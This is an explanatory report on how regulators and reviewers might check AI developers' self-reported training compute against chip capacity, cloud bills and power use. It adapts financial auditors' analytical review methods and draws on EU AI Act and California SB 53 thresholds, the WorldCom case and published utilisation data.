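# Checking AI developers' reported training compute against their total chip spending and capacity

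## What do developers report about training compute, and what can it be compared with?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Developers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Union and California use this count to decide which models and companies fall under special AI rules. Developers normally do the counting themselves, but others can compare the reported figure with quantities that should rise and fall with it, such as the number of AI chips the developer has, its cloud computing bills and the electricity its data centres use. Financial auditors use a similar method, called analytical review, to check a company's reported sales or wages.

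### Units

A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, uses that value in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how developers should count training compute. Few developers have only one kind of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Nvidia's older A100, which the Commission rounds to 300 trillion FLOP/s, counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 A100s count as roughly 3,000. A developer's fleet is all the chips it owns, rents or has on allocation at a given time.

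A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, and is the common unit for capacity, cloud bills and the length of training runs. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful model computation, and the Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. In one example, a language model's published training time of 370,000 H100-hours comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. In the same time, 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP.

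### Where a developer's chip-hours go

The final training run produces the released model. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment in an enormous collection of text. Post-training follows and consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The compute figure that a developer reports for a model usually covers little beyond this run.

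Research compute covers much more than the final training runs. It also includes the experiments that preceded them, abandoned runs, and the generation of training data. Inference means running a finished model for customers or the developer's own staff. Some capacity is also idle at any moment because chips are broken, waiting for a job, or not yet connected.

Research compute is hard to separate from inference compute. When an old model writes practice problems for a new one, the chips run the same kind of computation as when a model answers a customer. This work counts as research because of its purpose, which a meter on the chip cannot measure. Anyone who starts from a fleet's total chip-hours therefore has to rely on the developer's labels at some point.

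### Why the number matters in law

Erben, Negele and colleagues make the case for regulating by compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. Compute correlates with what a model can do, and developers can estimate it before training begins. It also correlates with developers' financial resources, so a threshold singles out the companies with the most resources. Erben and colleagues note that the correlation with capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is in use. The research group Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives an example of this weakening from OpenAI's models. A version with extra training in reasoning, o1-high, scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o had scored 48%, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute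 as GPT-4o's pre-training.

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must change the threshold when technology makes it out of date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the year's priorities, but the July text still had 10^25 FLOP.

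A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, the developer reports the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as "2.3×10^25", and describes how it estimated the figure. Because companies allocate chips long before a large run starts, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before pre-training. The reported figure may therefore be a forecast, and a reviewer should check whether the developer has updated it before comparing it with a year's chip records.

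The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But in November 2026, The Future Society and two other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

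California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the law covers any developer that has trained or started to train a model above it, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says the act separately defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

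New York's RAISE Act began with a similar approach. The 2025 bill combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold, which SB 53 lacked, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, so the bill's terms are not a reliable guide to the law. President Biden's executive order on AI also used a compute threshold, but it is no longer in effect.

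### What each rule counts

The EU and California both count the core of the final training run but differ on what else to include. *Recital 111* of the AI Act defines the cumulative total as the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation (producing training material with another model) and fine-tuning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises California's total as the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Epoch AI, whose estimates of other companies' models are a common reference, counts only pre-training and post-training.

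| Activity | European Commission | SB 53, per Orrick | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, discarded samples included | Not named | Left out |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Optional | Not named | Left out |
| Training reward models | Optional | Not named | Left out |
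| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | Optional | Not named | Left out |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Optional | Not named | Left out |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Optional | Not named | Left out |

Two of these rows need explaining. A reward model is a separate model that scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, which can make the small model appear to need remarkably little training compute. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. A developer that distils its products can truthfully report small totals while using most of its chip time on a large model that it never releases.

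Under the Commission's test, developers must count research compute only if it contributed to the model itself, rather than just teaching the staff something. They need not count an experiment that leads engineers to a better training method. By the same logic, they should not have to count an abandoned run unless they build the new model on its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), in which case the compute used to produce those weights counts. A reviewer therefore has to know what happened to each large run before deciding whether the developer was right to leave it out of the total.

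Synthetic data is the hardest item to trace. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for removing this requirement on the grounds that the compute spent on generating data has no direct connection to the data that reaches the final mixture. The practical difficulty is real, since a team may generate a data set for one project and use parts of it in another. But leaving out synthetic data could miss a substantial amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

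### How two honest totals can differ

Suppose two companies do identical work. Each uses 8.0×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.0×10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2.0×10^24 to generate synthetic data, the same proportion as phi-4. Both then publish the data. The first company leaves out the compute used to generate it, as the Commission permits, and reports a total of 9.0×10^24. The second includes that compute and reports 1.1×10^25. Only the second company exceeds the EU's threshold, though both followed the guidelines.

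If each company also spent 7.0×10^24 FLOP on failed experiments, reward models and evaluations, then each company's research chips performed 1.8×10^25 FLOP in total, twice what the first company reported. A reviewer who compared that report with the research chip-hours without asking about the counting rule would find half the compute missing and might wrongly suspect concealment.

Measurement error comes on top of this. The European Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They may work from chip records or from the model's size and the amount of data it trained on. A report of 9.0×10^24 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25, so the second significant figure in a notice is not very informative. With this margin, the true value could exceed 10^25 whenever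 the reported figure is above about 7.7×10^24.

Some counting conventions matter only when a reviewer compares reported compute with the hardware. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This takes chip time, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repeated operations. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, although chips perform low-precision operations faster. Two training runs with the same reported FLOP can therefore need quite different numbers of chip-hours.

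### What the figure can be compared with

Several quantities rise with training compute, and different organisations hold the records for each. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, though it may not know what the customer did with them. Erben and colleagues name compute providers among the third parties that could verify usage without seeing a developer's proprietary information. If a developer runs its own data centres, the reviewer must look to its chip suppliers and electricity company instead.

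| Quantity | Who has the exact figure | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The developer and its suppliers | Suppliers' total sales, announcements of large orders |
| Cloud bills and rented chip-hours | The developer and the cloud company | Contract announcements, press reports |
| Power capacity and electricity use | The data-centre operator and the utility | Planning documents, satellite images, company statements |
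| Company accounts | The developer and its financial auditor | Full accounts of listed companies, fragments for private ones |
| Chip-hours and duration of one training run | The developer | Technical reports on some models |
| Model size and amount of training data | The developer | Size for models with downloadable weights, sometimes the data total |

These records differ in how directly they relate to a single model. Company accounts cover a whole year and combine spending on AI chips with spending on buildings, salaries and other business. Power capacity is the most power a site can draw, whether the building is full or half empty. Cloud bills are more specific, since they often list chip-hours, but one bill can cover training, experiments and customer traffic together. Only the developer's own job records separate one run from another.

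Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's AI Office can request these documents, so it can see more than the public can. Training compute and training time together imply a minimum number of chips. If a developer doesn't know its energy consumption, Annex XI allows it to derive the figure from the computational resources used. A figure derived this way will agree with the reported compute even if the compute is wrong, whereas a meter reading from the utility would be independent evidence.

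In analytical review, a reviewer predicts the reported figure from related data (the expectation), compares it with the report, and asks for an explanation if the difference (the residual) exceeds a set size (the investigation threshold). Agreement shows only that the report is consistent with the other data. For example, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A reported training run of 2×10^25 FLOP would need about 11 million of those hours at 50% utilisation, or 5% of the total. If the run actually took 6×10^25 FLOP, it would have needed 16%, which the fleet could also supply. A report of 10^27 FLOP would fail the check, because the fleet could not perform that much computation in 90 days even at its full rated speed. Comparing a report with the whole fleet's capacity therefore detects impossibly high figures more easily than figures that are too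 low, which a developer near a legal threshold has reason to report.

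## How do financial auditors use ratio analysis, and how well does it work?

Financial auditors check many figures through tests of details, in which they inspect samples of invoices, contracts and bank records. Analytical review, which compares a total with an expectation built from related data, is quicker. In an example from CPA Practice Advisor (2024), an auditor calculates a year's interest from the company's debt and the interest rates, then compares the result with the interest expense in the books.

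Auditors in most countries follow ISA 520, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow AS 2305, which their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), issues.

### The steps

Suppose a company reports a payroll of $12.9 million. It had an average of 200 employees, and the average salary in their contracts was $60,000, so the auditor expects a payroll of about $12 million.

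Before relying on that number, the auditor has to judge whether the headcount and salary data are reliable. Under AS 2305, the auditor considers whether the data came from outside the company and, if not, whether the people who produced it were independent of those responsible for the payroll figure. A headcount from the personnel department is better than one from the payroll clerk, who could have added fake employees. The auditor also considers how well the company controls the system that holds the data, and whether anyone has audited the data recently. Under ISA 520, which New Zealand's XRB reissues as *ISA (NZ) 520*, auditors must also decide whether the method suits the claim they are testing.

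Next, the auditor checks that the expectation is precise enough. Australia's standard-setter, AUASB, says it must be precise enough to identify a misstatement that, alone or together with others, could make the accounts materially wrong. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. The auditor also uses materiality to set the investigation threshold, which is the largest difference between the expected and reported figures that they will accept without investigating. Here it might be $0.4 million.

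The actual difference is $0.9 million, so the auditor has to investigate. Managers may answer that staff worked overtime, which cost $0.6 million. Under AS 2305, auditors may find it helpful to reconsider their own method and ask management about the difference, but they should ordinarily find other evidence for what management tells them. Here, timesheets and bank payments would do. If they support the full $0.6 million, the remaining $0.3 million is below the threshold and the auditor can stop. Without an explanation, the auditor must test the payroll in some other way and treat the difference as a possible sign of a higher risk of misstatement. ISA 520 similarly requires auditors to question management, gather evidence on the answers and do further work as necessary.

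Both sets of rules limit how far an auditor can rely on analytical procedures. For the most serious risks, AS 2305 warns that these procedures alone are unlikely to be enough, and the international standards require some tests of details unless the auditor also relies on the company's controls. AS 2305 also describes analytical procedures as poorly suited to detecting fraud. Managers who can override a company's controls can adjust the records until the relationships between them look normal.

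### Planned changes to the standards

The PCAOB adopted the American standard on an interim basis in 2003 and has kept it largely unchanged. In June 2024 the board proposed a replacement that would forbid auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own figure, a mistake it calls circular auditing. The 2003 standard was still the published one in August 2026.

ISA 520 is also under revision. On 5 August 2026, IAASB (2026) released a draft for consultation, with comments due by 15 December. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the draft would cap the investigation threshold at performance materiality and require auditors to investigate every difference above it. Performance materiality is an amount auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for small errors that add up. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*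 (2026) schedules the final standard for the fourth quarter of 2027. Under the draft, the standard would take effect about 18 months after approval, so auditors would probably start using it in 2029.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, objected to the American proposal's fixed upper limit on the threshold (CAQ, 2024). Glover, Prawitt and Drake (2015) had earlier defended using rigorous analytical procedures on large accounts such as revenue, even when the threshold exceeds overall materiality. Such a test cannot find every error that matters, but it can provide strong evidence that there is no massive one. This argument also fits AI compute well. A reviewer who cannot distinguish 9×10^24 FLOP from 1.1×10^25 may still be able to rule out 10^26, and should report the result as an upper bound.

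### What makes an expectation precise

The interest calculation works because a contract fixes the rate. Other relationships are less predictable. Sales, for instance, depend on prices, volumes and product mix, and a fall in one can hide an error in another. AS 2305 notes that relationships are usually more predictable in a stable environment, and sometimes less predictable where managers have discretion. For example, a company can postpone advertising or repair a machine instead of replacing it, and the ratio of those expenses to sales will change even though the books are correct.

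Ratio analysis also works better on more detailed data. If a company's wages are $1 million a month and its staff add $0.3 million of false wages in December, the addition is 2.5% of the annual total, which a few extra employees could explain, but 30% of the December figure. For this reason, AS 2305 recommends monthly over annual amounts, and comparisons by location or line of business over company-wide ones. The benefit depends on having an independent expectation for each month, because splitting an annual estimate into twelve equal parts adds no information about December.

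The data should also come from a source that the audited party cannot control. If the auditor predicts sales from the sales department's own forecast, both numbers may contain the same error. The evidence on outside data is not clear-cut, though. In a 1982 study of audit errors, Hylas and Ashton found that documents from outside the company were no more likely to reveal an error than internal ones. Messier (1982), in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, replied that this meant little without knowing how much of each kind the auditors had examined. If 80% of the documents were internal, one would expect them to reveal most of the errors anyway.

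Auditors can also undermine a good expectation by looking at the company's figures first. The Journal of Accountancy describes research in which auditors tended to start from management's unaudited balances, which may bias the decision to investigate. A weak test also looks more convincing once it has given a reassuring result. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures* reports an experiment in which some auditors had to assess the weaknesses of a broad, company-wide comparison before calculating its result. They gave the comparison less weight than auditors who were not told to do this. The same instruction had no effect on graduate students, perhaps because they knew too little about what makes an estimate precise. A reviewer of training compute could take a similar precaution by writing down the expected figure, its margin of error and the threshold for investigating before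 opening the developer's report.

Auditors often fall short of the standards. When the PCAOB proposed its revision in 2024, its chair, Erica Williams, said inspections had found auditors who did not develop precise enough expectations.

### Completeness and classification

Auditors divide a company's accounts into claims, called assertions, and test each one separately. Completeness is the claim that the company has recorded everything it should have, so leaving out a supplier's bill is a completeness error. Classification is the claim that it has recorded each item under the right heading, so recording an electricity bill as the purchase of a machine is a classification error.

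Ratio analysis is useful for testing completeness because an auditor who samples recorded sales, as in a test of details, will never pick a sale that nobody recorded. The auditor can instead estimate total sales from production statistics or the shops' floor area, as AS 2305 suggests, and check whether recorded sales fall short.

Classification is harder to test with totals, because moving an item from one heading to another leaves the sum unchanged. The auditor needs an expectation of the amount under at least one of the two headings. Classification errors are common in ordinary audits. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) covers 717 misstatements that auditors reported from 58 Norwegian audits, and 115 of the corrections (16%) were reclassifications.

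Both claims apply to training compute. If a developer leaves a data centre out of its records, it has a completeness problem that a comparison with chip purchases or electricity bills might reveal. If it instead labels part of a training run as inference, the records still include every chip-hour and the total is correct.

### How often analytical review finds errors

Hylas and Ashton studied how auditors at the firm Peat Marwick first noticed 281 errors that they later corrected in 152 audits. Analytical review gave the first sign of 27% of the errors. Analytical review, conversations with the client, and expectations from the previous year's audit together gave the first sign of almost half.

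Messier found this encouraging, since analytical review probably costs less than tests of details, but he had several doubts. The study had no information on the companies' internal controls, so the auditors may have already known where the weak points were and looked there. Kinney, another audit researcher, pointed out in 1979 that the value of an early analytical review depends partly on how well those controls work. Messier was also puzzled that the method found small errors as readily as large ones, because a small error should not cause much of a fluctuation. Only 4% of the errors were intentional, but Messier warned against relying on that number because ordinary audit procedures may not find deliberate manipulation.

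The 27% is also a share of only the errors that auditors found, so it is not a detection rate for all errors. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* notes that most studies of this kind took their data from auditors' working papers, which cannot include errors that nobody noticed. If the Peat Marwick auditors had missed as many errors as they found, analytical review would have caught less than 14% of all errors.

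Later results were mixed. Wright and Ashton reported in 1989 that analytical review, client inquiry and prior-year expectations together gave the first sign of 50% of errors. Austen and colleagues studied audits of 1997 accounts by six audit firms in Norway and found that the figure was 29%, with analytical review alone accounting for 8 percentage points. Tests of details found 62% of the errors, compared with 48% in the earlier study. The Norwegian auditors were doing more detailed testing, which they often considered more effective or efficient than relying on computer controls. A procedure that auditors use less will find fewer errors, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that ratios had become less informative.

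Researchers can measure how many errors a method misses only if they know where all the errors are. In 1987, Kinney, and separately Loebbecke and Steinbart, therefore ran simulations in which they planted errors of known size in company accounts and applied different rules for when a change in a ratio deserves investigation. A rule raised a false alarm if it flagged clean accounts and missed an error if it passed altered ones. Kinney found that the pattern across several ratios was more informative than each ratio alone. Loebbecke and Steinbart were more pessimistic, concluding that a preliminary review of ratios was generally too weak to serve as substantive evidence by itself. A lower threshold for investigation catches more errors but causes more false alarms, and the only way to reduce both missed errors and false alarms is to predict more precisely what the ratio should be.

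I would expect the same trade-off in compute data, where the ratios are noisier than most payrolls.

### Comparing revenue with physical measures

Fraud is the harder test because someone is trying to make the figures look normal. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) examined whether physical measures could expose it, since shops and warehouses are harder to fake than sales figures. The study used companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had charged with overstating annual revenue. Auditing students at three universities matched each one with an honest competitor and collected measures of capacity, such as the number of retail outlets or the amount of warehouse space. The researchers then compared revenue growth with capacity growth from the year before the fraud to its first year.

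Revenue had outgrown capacity by more at the fraudulent companies than at their competitors. The gap still helped distinguish the two groups after the researchers accounted for other known signs of fraud. Brazel later told the Journal of Accountancy that a gap of 20% or more is worth investigating, and that about half of auditors use nonfinancial measures in some way.

A newer study compared several benchmarks and found that revenue at fraudulent companies grew 17.2% faster than the industry average, compared with 4.8% faster at other companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Comparisons with employee numbers and cash flow were also significant indicators of fraud. The industry average was a much stronger indicator than a company's own prior-year figures, and managers have less influence over it, but only 40% of the auditors surveyed used industry data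 at that stage of an audit.

These studies show that fraudulent and honest companies differ on average, but an auditor needs stronger evidence to accuse a particular company. Brazel and colleagues matched each fraudulent company with an honest one, but honest companies are far more common in the real economy. Suppose 10 companies in 1,000 commit fraud, and a test flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag 6 fraudulent companies and 99 honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for records, and most flagged companies will have a good explanation.

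The frauds also all involved exaggerated revenue, which rose above what the companies' buildings could support. A developer that under-reported its training compute would instead appear to have spare capacity, which is much easier to explain.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, is a closer parallel because it understated a cost. Its largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. Managers and investors watched line costs as a percentage of revenue. In 2003, an investigative committee of WorldCom's board reported that the company had made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to 2002. Over $7 billion of that reduced its reported line costs.

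WorldCom understated its costs in two ways. In 1999 and 2000, it released about $3.3 billion of accruals, which are estimates of bills that have yet to arrive, by lowering the estimates and counting the reductions as savings. Companies may do this when bills turn out smaller than expected, but WorldCom often had no such justification. Where it still owed the money, its liabilities were incomplete. Then, from early 2001 to early 2002, staff deliberately misclassified about $3.5 billion of line costs as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. An expense reduces profit immediately, whereas a company spreads the cost of an asset over several years.

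According to the SEC's complaint, WorldCom reported $14.7 billion of line costs for 2001, but the true amount was about $17.8 billion. Reported line costs were 42% of the reported revenue of $35.2 billion, when they should have been just over 50%.

WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, relied heavily on analytical procedures. According to the committee, Andersen was reassured by the absence of large variances and did too little detailed testing. But the steady ratio of line costs to revenue was itself odd, because telephone companies had built too much capacity, prices were falling, and WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity it could not fill. An auditor working from those facts would have expected line costs to take a growing share of revenue. Carrying forward an earlier ratio instead gave WorldCom's executives a target, and they adjusted the books to match it.

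A comparison of totals would not have exposed the asset entries either, because WorldCom had paid the $3.5 billion and recorded it in its books under another heading. The company's internal auditors discovered the entries in 2002 by tracing them through the computerised general ledger, the master record of all its accounts. WorldCom had refused Andersen's request for access to that ledger.

### How AI compute data compare

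AI compute data meet some of the conditions for a precise expectation better than ordinary accounts do. The main weaknesses are that relationships in the data change quickly and that the developer decides how to label each job.

| Condition | Where compute data meet it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible relationship | Chip-hours and rated speed put a physical ceiling on FLOP | The developer chooses how much of that ceiling goes to training |
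| Stable relationship | One large run on one type of chip can have fairly steady utilisation | Fleets, chip types and workloads can change within a year |
| Detailed data | Job records can show the chips and hours for each run | Outsiders mostly see company-wide or annual totals |
| Inputs outside the developer's control | Cloud companies, chip suppliers and utilities hold their own records | The purpose of a job usually comes from the developer's label |
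| Tested controls | Cloud bills feed into accounts that financial auditors examine | Job labels have no direct effect on those accounts |
| Comparable companies | Several developers train large models | They are few, differ in strategy and publish little |

Reviewers of compute reports have an advantage over financial auditors because a chip cannot exceed its rated speed at a given precision, while no physical limit prevents a company from doubling its sales per shop. To catch a report that is too low, however, the reviewer needs to know how the developer normally divides its chip-hours. Last year's division may be a poor guide if the developer has since doubled its fleet or started serving a popular product.

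The developer in the previous section had 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It recorded 11 million for the final training run, 85 million for other research, 110 million for inference and 10 million as idle. If the run really took 34 million chip-hours and staff labelled 23 million of them as inference, the records would still add up to 216 million and match the cloud bill and the electricity meter. To find the error, the reviewer would need a separate expectation for inference, perhaps based on the number and length of the answers the models produced. If that came to 87 million chip-hours, the recorded figure would be 26% higher than expected.

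## How is the expected figure calculated?

The calculation starts from an identity that holds for any developer and any period:

total chip-hours = final training runs + other research + inference + idle

The two sides balance even when some labels are wrong, so the identity becomes a test only once the reviewer replaces one of the developer's entries with an estimate from other data. Three conversions supply those estimates:

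- chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour
- available chip-hours = average fleet × hours in the period

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The European Commission gives developers a formula for the first conversion in reverse, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the rated speed and the utilisation to get FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines the first two conversions to turn a model's FLOP into dollars.

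Outsiders sometimes know more about the cluster used for a training run than about how many FLOP the run took. To estimate the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. This method doesn't require assuming a utilisation rate, but the range is wide, from 86 million chip-hours with the lowest values to 396 million with the highest.

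A reviewer can also estimate FLOP from the model's design. Training a large language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, or experts. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token.

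*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) uses the chip-based calculation to check whether a small Italian model exceeded the EU threshold. The calculation multiplies the A100-hours of each training stage by the chip's rated speed and the utilisation observed in that stage. About 250,000 chip-hours gave a total of 5.7×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. At €2 an hour, the cost was about €500,000. The design-based formula, applied to the model's roughly 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens, gives 4.5×10^22 FLOP. That is about a fifth lower, which is reasonable agreement for two methods that share almost no data.

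### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports a final training run of 5×10^25 FLOP and had an average of 100,000 H100s over a year. Its fleet had 876 million chip-hours available. At $2 an hour, the bill for all of them is $1.75 billion. The reviewer doesn't know the run's utilisation and tries three values:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours for the run | Share of the fleet's year | Cost at $2 an hour |
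|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56 million | 6.4% | $112 million |
| 35% | 40 million | 4.6% | $80 million |
| 45% | 31 million | 3.6% | $62 million |

The final training run is a small part of the total in every case. Suppose the developer recorded 40 million chip-hours for that run, 400 million for other research, 350 million for inference and 86 million idle. Research compute, which includes the final run, is 440 million chip-hours and costs $880 million.

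### What each ratio can test

From these figures the reviewer can calculate four ratios, and compare each with its value in earlier periods.

| Ratio | In the example | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs ÷ research spending | $80 million ÷ $880 million = 9% | Whether the declared runs are unusually small or large for the research budget | Whether the rest went to experiments or to an undeclared run |
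| Final runs ÷ fleet hours | 40 million ÷ 876 million = 4.6% | Whether the fleet could have performed the run | Whether the run was larger than reported |
| Implied utilisation: reported FLOP ÷ (run's chip-hours × 3,600 × rated speed) | 35% | Whether the reported FLOP and chip-hours fit together | Whether both leave out the same work |
| Implied price: total bill ÷ declared chip-hours | $2.00 | Whether the declared hours account for the whole bill | What the chips were doing |
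| Change in any of these over time | No earlier year to compare | Whether something changed suddenly | Whether the developer changed its strategy or its labels |

Implied utilisation is the most useful of these for checking a single run, because it cannot physically exceed 100%. If the job records showed only 12 million chip-hours, the implied utilisation would be 117%, so the developer must have overstated the FLOP, left out some hours or used a faster number format. If the records showed 100 million chip-hours, the implied utilisation would be 14%. The run could have been inefficient, or the FLOP figure could be too low. But a developer that leaves a whole training stage out of both the FLOP and the chip-hours can still get a normal 35%.

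The implied price, which is the bill divided by the declared chip-hours, can be checked in a similar way. If the developer's contracts set a price of $2 per chip-hour and it declares only 700 million chip-hours, its $1.75 billion bill implies a price of $2.50, and about a fifth of the hours it paid for are missing from the declaration. This check requires a known contract price. Denain and Wu didn't have one, so they assumed $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, the same bill could buy between 580 million and 1.17 billion chip-hours.

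A share of spending is also different from a share of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug. If the invented developer's final run achieved 35% utilisation and its other research 20%, the run's 9% of research spending produced 15% of research FLOP.

### Measured utilisation

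Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Recent training reports give lower figures than the Commission's 50%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model trained on H100s. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the report on the Indian model Evon, gives 31–32.5% for fine-tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's much larger model, gives 21% at best for pre-training.

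Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) looked at many jobs at once in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. A review of the company's large internal clusters found that training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% that the team considers healthy. Only about a fifth of the fleet's workloads reported utilisation. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs, mean utilisation was 25%.

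| Training work | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* | H100 | 38–43% |
| Evon fine-tuning, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | H200 | 31–32.5% |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs, Pedersen and colleagues | H100 | 25% on average |
| EngGPT2 pre-training, Ciarfaglia and colleagues | A100 | 21% on average, 31% at peak |
| EngGPT2 long-context training and mid-training | A100 | 14% and 8% |
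| EngGPT2 post-training | A100 | Below 10% |
| Beam pre-training, *Beam Model Technical Report* | GB300 | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |
| Beam mid-training on shorter and longer texts | GB300 | 13.7% and 7.7% |

(Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more carefully chosen data and often longer texts.)

The type of model explains part of the spread. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models that differed in their number of experts. Average utilisation on H100s fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours. Job size is a poor guide to utilisation. At Nvidia, jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, but those on 5,888 chips averaged less than 14%. If the invented developer's model is a mixture of experts and achieved only 18% utilisation, as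 Beam did, its run took 78 million chip-hours, almost twice the central estimate.

Developers also define utilisation in different ways. Many published figures cover only the time when a run is working normally, whereas a cloud bill also includes time lost to crashes and restarts. Goodput is the share of a run's time spent on work that is retained in the final model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore divides a model's FLOP by utilisation × goodput to get a quantity proportional to its chip-hours.

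Reflection's Beam model shows how much the choice of utilisation figure matters. It has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. At the rated speed Reflection uses, 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the implied utilisation is 13%. The company's 18% average excludes 1.7 days when the cluster did other work and most of the time lost to 103 recoveries from failures. Goodput was 77%, and multiplying 18% by this gives about 14%, close to the implied figure. A reviewer who used the steady 21% would have expected only 2.0 million chip-hours, leaving 1.2 million unexplained.

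The bill for such a run may be even larger. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work until needed. A customer that rents whole racks therefore pays for 12.5% more chip-hours than the main job uses.

Published chip-hours can also be incomplete. The Evon report excludes tests, discarded runs and retries from its table, but its entry for long-context training includes startup and recovery. Dividing FLOP by such a total gives a utilisation that is hard to compare with other developers' figures. Some developers do not track utilisation for every job. *It's All Training* (2026), a report on a small project, assumes 20% for this reason.

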